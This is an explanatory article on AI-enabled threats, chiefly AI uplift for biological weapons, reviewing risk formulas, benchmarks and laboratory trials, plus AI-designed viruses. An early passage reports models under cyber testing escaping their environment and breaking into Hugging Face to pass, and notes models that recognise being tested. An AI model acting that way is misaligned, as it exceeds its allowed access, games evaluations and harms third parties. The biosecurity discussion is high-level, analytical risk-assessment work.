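# Near-term AI-enabled threats: engineered pathogens, attacks on critical infrastructure and chatbot manipulation of vulnerable people

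## What an AI-enabled threat event is and how its risk is judged

An AI-enabled threat event is a hostile act in which help from an AI system made a difference to the attempt or its result. Public discussion of the near term centres on three kinds: attempts to make lethal pathogens, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (services such as water, power, hospitals and transport, whose failure would endanger the public), and the manipulation of vulnerable people through chatbots. The AI systems involved are mostly general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They learn patterns from large amounts of text and other data, and can answer technical questions, write software, hold a conversation or operate a computer. Most of the abilities that make them useful to ordinary people are also useful to attackers.

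An event counts as an AI-enabled threat event only if someone intended harm and the AI's help made a difference. If an extortion gang uses a chatbot to polish a ransom note that any free translation service could have handled, the event doesn't count, because the crime would have gone the same way without AI. If a water company's own AI software misreads a sensor and shuts off a pump, the event doesn't count even if the public suffers badly, because nobody intended harm. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines for AI developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also leave out accidents. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that follow from wide deployment across society). Threat events fall under malicious use.

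The boundary between deliberate attacks and unintended harm is harder to draw for chatbots than for the other two threats. A scammer who sets up a chatbot to win a lonely pensioner's trust commits a hostile act. If a companion app's flattery deepens an unwell user's delusion and nobody intended it, the user is harmed and the company may have been negligent, but there is no attacker.

The term also excludes AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them, which researchers call misalignment. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested on their hacking skills had escaped the test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, to help themselves pass (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). No human attacker chose the target. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington research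 institute CSIS, points out that a model can also be dangerous without being misaligned, because it may obey a malicious user.

The three threats have little in common beyond the technology and a malicious user, but their grouping is older than ChatGPT. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence named five AI-related threats in *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the opening chapter of its final report: AI-generated propaganda, the harvesting of personal data to target individuals, faster cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and AI-enabled biotechnology. The commission understood a threat as an adversary's capability paired with a vulnerability, and proposed grading threats by seriousness, likelihood, imminence and tractability. All three of today's threats have a precursor on that list, though the link to chatbot manipulation is distant. The commission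 had in mind foreign states sending tailored messages to millions of citizens, not one isolated person talking to a chatbot every night for months. Nearly all AI companies' safety policies now set triggers for both biological and cyber misuse, according to James Q Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

### Threat actors

A threat actor is the person, group or state that attempts the harm. Most discussion covers four types: the lone novice, the criminal group, the trained specialist and the state. These types can overlap, since a criminal group can hire a specialist or work under a state's protection. Zhang therefore proposes describing actors by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. To assess how AI companies should guard their models against theft, the RAND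 Corporation, a US research institute, uses five tiers of attacker, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. An attacker in the second tier, for example, is one person with real security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000.

The same AI help makes more difference to some actors than to others. CSIS pictures an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. The rungs are expertise, money, premises, materials and staff, and every actor starts with some of them. AI can add rungs, and how much they help depends on which ones the actor was missing.

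If a model could explain a difficult laboratory technique as well as a good university teacher, a novice would learn a great deal but would still lack the materials, equipment and practical skill needed for an attack. A trained specialist might need help only with a neighbouring field, and that help could be decisive for someone who lacks just one or two of the necessary skills. A state programme would mainly save time, because its staff already know the technique. If the model instead wrote persuasive messages in forty languages, a criminal group would probably gain most, because it already has ways to collect the money but has lacked the staff to write to so many victims.

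Existing modelling suggests that AI helps attackers unevenly. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped low-level or high-level attackers more.

Many AI companies are vague about who they think might misuse their models. Zhang collected the descriptions of such actors in twelve developers' safety policies. The start-up Magic specified a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and several described no actor at all. These descriptions matter for interpreting test results, because a government can learn almost nothing about how much a model would help a virologist from a finding that it does little for undergraduates.

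### What AI can add

AI can give an attacker knowledge, labour and unattended action. Knowledge includes explanations, plans and advice on why something failed. Labour is work the attacker might know how to do but could not afford, such as writing code or carrying on thousands of conversations at once. Unattended action, the newest of the three, comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps and little or no human supervision. Hugging Face described the July 2026 intrusion as the work of an AI agent from beginning to end. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete by themselves was doubling every few months.

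None of this supplies the physical part of an attack. The U.S. AI Safety Institute observed that harm to the public usually requires a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them. Others need equipment, restricted materials or a means of distribution. Cyberattacks have the fewest such steps, which is largely why AI has changed them soonest.

How much of this help reaches attackers depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close accounts and add safety classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer cannot recall it, see what people do with it or stop them from retraining it to remove its safeguards. Zhang cites an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the best open-weight models lag the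 best closed ones by six months to a year. If that holds, a dangerous ability that first appears behind a company's safeguards will be available without them fairly soon afterwards.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with other available means, such as an internet search. A claim about uplift means little without a stated baseline. An Amazon policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Others use the term more loosely. RAND researchers have applied it to any improvement in human performance from AI, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents.

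The risk that AI adds is commonly measured against one of two baselines. The first is a world without AI. The second, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended, counts existing models among the tools attackers already have, which isolates the "marginal risk" of a new model. If an open-weight model already offers some kind of dangerous help, a new model of equal ability adds almost no marginal risk, even though AI as a whole contributes as much as before. The marginal baseline suits a company deciding whether to release a model. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has brought needs the baseline without AI, because many releases can each add little risk but together add a lot.

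The clearest way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. Random assignment balances other differences between the groups, so a gap in results probably comes from the AI. Trials of AI are unusually easy to spoil, because people in the group without AI may secretly use it and a company may update the model halfway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns against generalising from one trial, since it tests a particular model, task and set of participants.

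### Expected harm

Uplift describes what an attacker can do. Risk depends also on how many people try and how much damage follows. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, combine these in a formula for each route of attack:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm of a success, in whatever unit suits the threat, such as deaths or dollars. AI's contribution is the difference between the product with AI and the product without it:

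AI's contribution = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks values with AI and 0 those without. Adding up the differences over all routes gives the total.

Because the terms are multiplied, modest changes compound. If AI doubled both the number of attempts (N) and the chance of success (P), expected harm would quadruple. N can rise even if AI teaches nobody anything, provided more people come to believe they could carry out an attack. An attack in several stages succeeds only if every stage does, so Anterola and colleagues calculate P by multiplying the chances of success at each stage, assuming the earlier stages have succeeded. Help with a stage that was already easy therefore barely changes P, while help with the hardest stage can change it enormously, unless the attacker still cannot complete some other stage.

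Murray and colleagues use nearly the same scheme, but split N into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. In their cyber models, AI seemed to increase both the number of attacks and their quality, and no single factor explained most of its effect.

The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber inputs as illustrative and judge the biological evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, turns test results into an annual estimate, but with high uncertainty. A better argument for using numbers, which Murray and colleagues give, is that experts who write them down can find out exactly where they disagree. For example, two people who both call AI-assisted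 bioterrorism "a serious risk" may have quite different estimates of N.

Expected harm is an average, so it also doesn't distinguish frequent, small harms from rare, large ones. A fraud that ruins a few people every week and a pandemic that might come once in a century could have similar expected harm, but no government would prepare for them in the same way.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about the terms of the formula comes in four main kinds, which differ in how close they come to real harm.

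Knowledge tests, in which researchers mark a model's answers to set questions, are the furthest from an actual threat event. One well-known test has 322 questions about solving practical laboratory problems, written by virologists with doctorates. Such tests are inexpensive and repeatable, and a poor score is some reassurance. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a person could get it out of the model and act on it. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, so the results can also miss dangers.

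Controlled trials with people come closer to measuring real risk because they measure what a person achieves, and they are the best evidence that AI caused a difference. However, their results depend heavily on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with the internet alone. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 novices over eight weeks in a real laboratory. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core work, against 6.6% of those without, a difference well within chance. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models it used are now more than a year old. Even so, the fourfold gain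 on the computer would have been a very poor forecast of the laboratory result. Trials also can't be used to estimate N, because their participants are volunteers rather than terrorists.

AI companies' reports of misuse provide some evidence about N. They describe criminals and state-linked groups using the companies' models in cyber operations, which shows that real attackers find the tools worth trying. Because the reports have no comparison group, they rarely show whether an attacker would have succeeded without AI. Each company sees only its own service, catches only some of the misuse there, and decides what to publish. The reports don't cover misuse of downloaded open-weight models.

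Attributed attacks are the strongest evidence that a threat is real. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and, for these threats, whether AI played a part. A well-documented case shows that this kind of attack can succeed and how much harm it did. Investigators must still judge what would have happened without AI, often without the attacker's records. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the victim could tell that an AI agent was at work and suspected a leading AI laboratory, but the confirmation came from OpenAI. Criminals and hostile states seldom provide such confirmation. A lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, at least for rare catastrophes. Even if the chance of disaster were 5% a year, four years would most likely pass without one.

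## Where AI helps and does not help in making a biological weapon

A biological weapon causes disease or death with a living agent, such as a bacterium or virus, or with a toxin that a living thing produces. The work of making one falls roughly into six stages: finding information, choosing or designing the agent, obtaining materials, producing the agent, testing it and releasing it. So far AI has made parts of this work easier, but *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) found no credible claim that a model had suggested a previously unknown route to a biological weapon.

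### What AI adds at each stage

The table draws on three broad reviews: the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026). A limit counts as digital if better software or data could remove it, and as physical if someone has to own or do something in the real world to overcome it.

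| Stage | Does the evidence find that AI helps? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Yes, clearly | Digital, and weakening |
| Design | Yes for single molecules, much less for viruses | Digital |
| Materials | A little, with planning | Physical and legal |
| Production | With advice; the effect on results is uncertain | Physical |
| Testing | With interpreting results, less with obtaining them | Physical |
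| Release | Little public evidence | Physical |

Much of what an attacker would want to know is already public, but it is scattered and technical. A chatbot can gather it, explain it and answer questions about the user's specific problem. Chan and colleagues describe an early classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which chatbots took less than an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest ways of acquiring them, though someone who can name a pathogen is still very far from possessing it.

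In March 2025, the National Academies committee reported on three design tasks of rising difficulty. It found that AI tools could already design simple molecules such as toxins, though the harm from these would probably stay local. The tools could at best model a few very specific features relevant to making an existing pathogen more harmful, because data were scarce and the biology involves many interacting parts. No tool could design a complete virus. Within months, new research had made part of that last finding out of date.

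AI can advise an attacker on materials, but the attacker still has to get equipment and controlled substances from people who may ask questions, including DNA suppliers that check orders.

Production is mostly bench work. Experiments often fail for obscure reasons, so a model that can suggest what went wrong is useful to anyone in a laboratory. It is less clear whether such a model helps a beginner get a working result, and the trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit. Testing is hard to avoid because many AI-generated designs don't work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone has to make and evaluate a design before anyone knows whether it has practical value. AI can then help to interpret the results and improve the next design.

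Public evidence is scarcest on the release of a pathogen, because most published tests measure knowledge, design or laboratory work. The closest exception is a RAND exercise on whole attack plans, which found no statistically significant difference in viability between plans made with and without a chatbot. RAND published it in January 2024, and the models it tested are long out of date. Some of this gap in the evidence is deliberate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who study weapons development risk breaking security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, so they often study harmless stand-in tasks instead. Governments also classify much of the other relevant data.

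### Chatbots and biological design tools

Two kinds of AI are relevant to making a biological weapon, chatbots and biological design tools. Chatbots work mainly in ordinary language. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or propose molecules or genomes. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separated the two kinds because they create different risks, and later reviews have kept the distinction.

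Chatbots matter mainly for novices, who need explanations more than anything else software can provide. A design tool gives a novice very little. Its output may be a long DNA sequence, and the user has to know what to ask for, judge which candidates are plausible, and then make and test them. A specialist can do those things, and can use the tool to search far more possibilities than anyone could examine by hand. Sandbrink therefore expected chatbots in particular to lower the barriers to misuse. The greater fear was that the two technologies would converge, making the worst possible harm more severe and enabling many more people to cause it.

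The match between tool and user is only approximate. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from a chatbot than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Experts in the field mainly gain speed and breadth. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* treats lower barriers as the most immediate danger and AI-assisted pathogen design as the most serious in the long term.

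Design tools are also harder to control than chatbots, which developers can train to refuse dangerous requests. A design tool works on sequences and has no representation of its user's intent, so Chan and colleagues conclude that safety depends mostly on outside controls such as restricting access. Many tools have no such restrictions. One analysis counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools, examined 57 of the most advanced, and rated 23% of those, or about 13 tools, as having high potential for misuse. About eight of the 13 were fully open source, so nobody can recall them. A separate survey, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools.

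The distinction is becoming less useful as AI agents learn to run design tools for users, who can now make requests in plain English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on how much easier this makes the tools to use, and called the effect on overall risk unclear. Even if the agent works perfectly, a novice has only a design and must still carry out all the physical stages that follow.

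### AI-designed viruses

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released a study in which they used AI models to generate complete genomes for new viruses. The journal *Science* published it in August 2026, and it featured in that autumn's debate about AI and biological weapons. The viruses are bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria, in this case *E. coli*. According to Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, the models produced nearly 300 designs, of which 16 worked. Some of the new viruses killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus the team started from, so the researchers hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

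This was an advance because earlier AI work had mostly produced individual genes or proteins, and the parts of a genome depend on one another so closely that a single mutation can make the genome useless. The National Academies' finding that no tool could design a virus therefore no longer holds, at least for small viruses that infect bacteria.

The study did not show that AI can design a virus that infects people. The models' developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* explains that one of the models later performed poorly when its developers tested it on proteins from human viruses. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the designs were more than 90% similar to known bacteriophages. About 19 in 20 designs failed,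 and finding the ones that worked took an expert team with a well-equipped laboratory.

A working virus isn't necessarily dangerous. Chan and colleagues treat writing a genome, building a viable organism and producing a hazardous one as separate achievements, and they stress that novelty alone does not make a sequence harmful. Researchers can test whether a bacteriophage works by seeing whether it kills bacteria in a dish, but that kind of test can't show how a virus would spread among people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. But Chan and colleagues, writing later, know of no published study in which anyone designed a new human pathogen with AI and confirmed it by experiment. If they are right, those designs are only predicted to be more harmful.

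In a commentary that *Science* published alongside the study, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University praised the decision to leave out human viruses but warned that others could partly undo that safeguard. They want nobody to use such models to generate genomes for viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that researchers don't have a good sense of whether it would take six months, a year or longer to get from the first signs of viral design ability to full ability.

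### The 40,000 toxic molecules

An older result often comes up in the same debate. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues used an AI drug-discovery model to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, and it produced 40,000 candidates within six hours. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites the exercise in its discussion of biological weapons and adds that some of the molecules were deadlier than known chemical weapons. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review Japan put the figure in the headline of its article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons").

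The figure counts molecules that a computer model predicted would be toxic. It doesn't establish that any of them is as toxic as predicted, or that anyone could make it. The size of the list is not very informative either, since the program can keep generating molecules. Chemists had discovered extremely poisonous substances long before AI, so attackers were never short of candidates. Chan and colleagues draw the narrower lesson that people can redirect a beneficial tool towards a harmful goal. That is a reasonable warning about dual-use research, which can serve medicine or defence but also an attack.

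The exercise provides little evidence about pathogens because the molecules were chemicals. A pathogen is dangerous because, unlike a chemical, it reproduces inside its victims and, in the worst cases, spreads from one to the next. Chemists have measured the toxicity of a great many compounds, so a model can learn to predict it. But the National Academies committee found that the available data on the traits that make a pathogen spread or cause severe disease were inadequate.

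### The argument over hands-on skill

Sceptics doubt that information was ever the main obstacle. Laboratory biology relies on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain through repetition and struggle to put into writing. On this view, a chatbot could give a novice excellent instructions, but the novice would still lack the practice needed to follow them well.

The sceptics' best evidence comes from past attempts. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had plenty of money, its own premises and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin and released material in and around Tokyo several times, but investigators have linked no deaths to those releases. Its mass killings were carried out with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. CNAS's *AI and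 the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) finds that other non-state groups have also made many attempts with limited success, and attributes this to the complexity of the task. The best-known exception is the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent them. Some experts still dispute that, but if the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skills that Aum lacked.

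The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina gives a biological reason for doubt in *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026). Viruses tend to be highly lethal or highly contagious but not both, and engineering a way around that trade-off is very hard. Smallpox was an exception, killing about three in ten of the people it infected while still spreading readily. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that the people who want to carry out a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources to do it.

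That last point can also support the opposite conclusion, because if the world has been safe since few people have both the motive and the skill, then anything that spreads the skill is dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this argument. Transformer quotes it but notes that such warnings rest on limited evidence.

Aum was rich and determined, but it failed with the information and skills available to it thirty years ago. We can't infer from this how the cult would have done with an expert adviser on call. Sandbrink thought language models might remove some of the barriers that earlier weapons programmes met. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can discuss a failed experiment with its user, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some models can now advise in real time over video and audio. The report also concludes that models can supply some kinds of tacit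 knowledge. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how much of this practical skill can be taught through instructions. Good advice could fix the problem if a beginner misreads a result, but it will help much less if the beginner has never done the work by hand. Chan and colleagues describe a recent analysis arguing that experts have exaggerated the barrier and that current models can accurately guide a user through demanding work with viruses. Accurate instructions are necessary for that argument, but somebody still has to follow them. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues also conclude that models may be materially lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. However, their participants worked entirely on computers, so the result bears more on information and design than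 on production.

Automation could reduce the need for manual skill, because a robot can do laboratory work that its user has not been trained to do. In one project that Chan and colleagues review, an AI-directed robot grew cells about as well as people do. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had autonomously designed and run 36,000 biological experiments, according to Asia Times' *Humanity isn’t ready for AI’s biological threat*. A novice might not need to own the robots. CNAS warned in 2024 that attackers could make up for some of the experimental skill they lack by hiring cloud laboratories, which carry out experiments for remote customers.

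These examples weaken the sceptics' case more than the chatbot tests do, because they involve physical work, but they don't yet overturn it. Established organisations with trained staff ran the projects and didn't test whether an outsider could use such a laboratory to do something dangerous. An attacker would have to build an automated laboratory or submit orders to an existing one, which could inspect them. CNAS found that most, but not all, cloud laboratories screened orders for malicious activity.

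For now, AI probably gives the most help to people with some training and access to a laboratory. Chan and colleagues reach a similar view of organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment. They also single out insiders, because they can bypass checks that would stop a stranger. However, the trials by Hong and by Zhang both recruited novices.

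## What tests of biological assistance have found

AI models now outscore experts on many written biology tests, but the largest trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit for novices. Researchers have used question sets, planning exercises and laboratory trials, and have generally found less benefit the closer the test comes to what an attacker would have to do.

### Question sets

Most question sets test the model alone and compare its score with experts' scores. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models since late 2023 and published its first overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025. In that report, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on a set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models overtook them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to 1.6 times as high, or about 61%. On questions about why an experiment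 had failed, the experts scored 44% and the best models roughly 83%.

Newer tests have AI agents carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) uses multi-step computer tasks that require both biology and programming, and the leading agents match or exceed experts. But AISI found that agents could look up the components of a plasmid, a ring of DNA widely used in genetic engineering, yet struggled to produce a complete design. AISI's overview covers models released up to October 2025, so newer agents may no longer struggle with this.

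Models also struggle to decide what to do next in a research project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of real drug-discovery and genomics work and asked which experiment should follow. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the strongest models of autumn 2026, each met about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed they had the necessary knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't. The test has only 20 tasks, and it marks agents against what the laboratory decided, which may not have been the only sensible choice.

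Real laboratory data are also messier than most test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces a test built on raw data from 100 routine tasks. OpenAI built the test because those based on images and charts selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

A high score on any of these tests doesn't prove uplift. Because experts write the questions, they contain the relevant details and correct terms. A novice may not know which details matter or notice when an answer is wrong. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares the problem to memorising a driver's manual, which doesn't necessarily predict how well someone will drive.

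In the computer-based trial by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, novices using AI did much worse than AI alone on one test of molecular biology, scoring 25% against 49%. AI still helped the novices a great deal overall. Their accuracy across all the tests was just over 17%, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. (The fourfold improvement that the researchers report is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy.) On a set of virology questions, novices using AI beat experts by 28% to 22%, although the experts had no more than half an hour for each question.

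AI made no significant difference on one long virology problem, for which the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper. They suspect that this removed the need to find the right source, the part of the work where AI would have helped most. Their explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants.

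### Planning exercises

In a planning exercise, people write a plan and experts score it. This captures the interaction between user and model, which most question sets leave out, but nobody carries out the plan.

AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology task. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If one in ten people had succeeded without AI, for example, about one in three would have succeeded with it. AISI also tested some AI-generated protocols in a laboratory to check that its marking scheme rewarded instructions that worked.

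A protocol covers only one part of an attack, but Amazon has tested whole plans, on a much larger scale than earlier studies. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts to plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The 139 people assigned to biology had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a degree in the subject. Some planned with an unreleased model, some with an ordinary search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. The experts who marked the plans did not know which had involved AI.

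The study found no material uplift in biology. To count as material, an improvement on at least one measure had to be statistically significant and amount to at least 10% of the marking scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. A real benefit in only one of those settings would not have counted. The radiological plans did meet the standard, so the method could detect uplift. Amazon then changed the model and reported that it no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested.

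The results from AISI and Amazon differ but are compatible. AI can improve the written instructions for one stage without making a whole plan much more likely to succeed, particularly if the plan also depends on getting materials, avoiding the police and releasing the agent. The studies also used different models.

Two planning studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, though people still cite them as reassurance. As Gupta and colleagues note, the RAND exercise mentioned earlier involved 15 small teams and models from the summer of 2023. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared people using GPT-4 and the internet with people using the internet alone. Its participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With GPT-4, the biologists' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and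 the students' answers scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

OpenAI's figures suggested that trained people might benefit more than beginners, and newer evidence suggests the same. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned responses to biological scenarios. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully viable. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it had little to gain from finding that the product helped.

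### Trials in real laboratories

Laboratory trials are the most realistic tests that researchers can safely run, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is by far the largest public one. It ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and about four in five were undergraduates. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

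Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five harmless tasks that together modelled the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was the number of people who completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

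That result is also very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. Independent forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Because hardly anyone in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

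Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. On one task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead on 21 of them. The steps build on one another, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

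A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers ran this analysis because completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. Still, it suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 did not give beginners a very large advantage in the lab.

By the eighth week of the trial, participants with AI had become less confident that it was helping, while those without it had become more confident that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. This fits the argument about hands-on skill, since a video can show how to hold and move things in a way that text can't. It may also mean that participants were not getting the best out of the models, as four in ten of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But heavier users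 did no better than light ones on the one task where the researchers could check.

Completing the core set was much easier than making a weapon would be. The researchers supplied the premises, equipment and materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project.

A smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government weapons laboratory, is suggestive at best. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common, harmless procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet and ChatGPT o1, an early reasoning model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people succeeded with AI and one without. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four with AI and three without, but the paper's description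 of the second attempts adds up to only two successes without AI.

These numbers are too small to establish a difference, and specialists helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The observations are more useful than the totals. An earlier version of the assistant, which used audio and video, repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-based model largely avoided this problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should focus on recording how AI helps or hinders, because they will rarely be large enough to produce statistically significant results.

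AISI is more positive about how much models help with laboratory work. It reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how much of that success was due to AI. Novices who were more motivated or better organised might have both asked more questions and done better work.

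### Why trials lag behind models

Laboratory trials take so long that the AI models they test are old by the time the results are published. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, the trial by Hong and colleagues took four people more than a year of dedicated work. Cost was a smaller obstacle, as the trial's $1.9 million falls between METR's figures of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology question sets. METR expects future trials to go faster now that researchers have learned how to run them, but researchers will still have to recruit and train participants for each trial and give them weeks in the laboratory.

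OpenAI released GPT-5 during the eight-week trial, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended. Participants could use both models but had little time to benefit from them. The results appeared in February 2026, and developers have since released several more generations of models. Question sets are far quicker to run than a trial of this kind. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that works on biological risks, received access to OpenAI's new model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

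The delay matters because some participants in the 2025 trial failed after getting bad advice, not only because they lacked practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026 by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans of SecureBio and RAND, examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. It focused on one decision that participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded.

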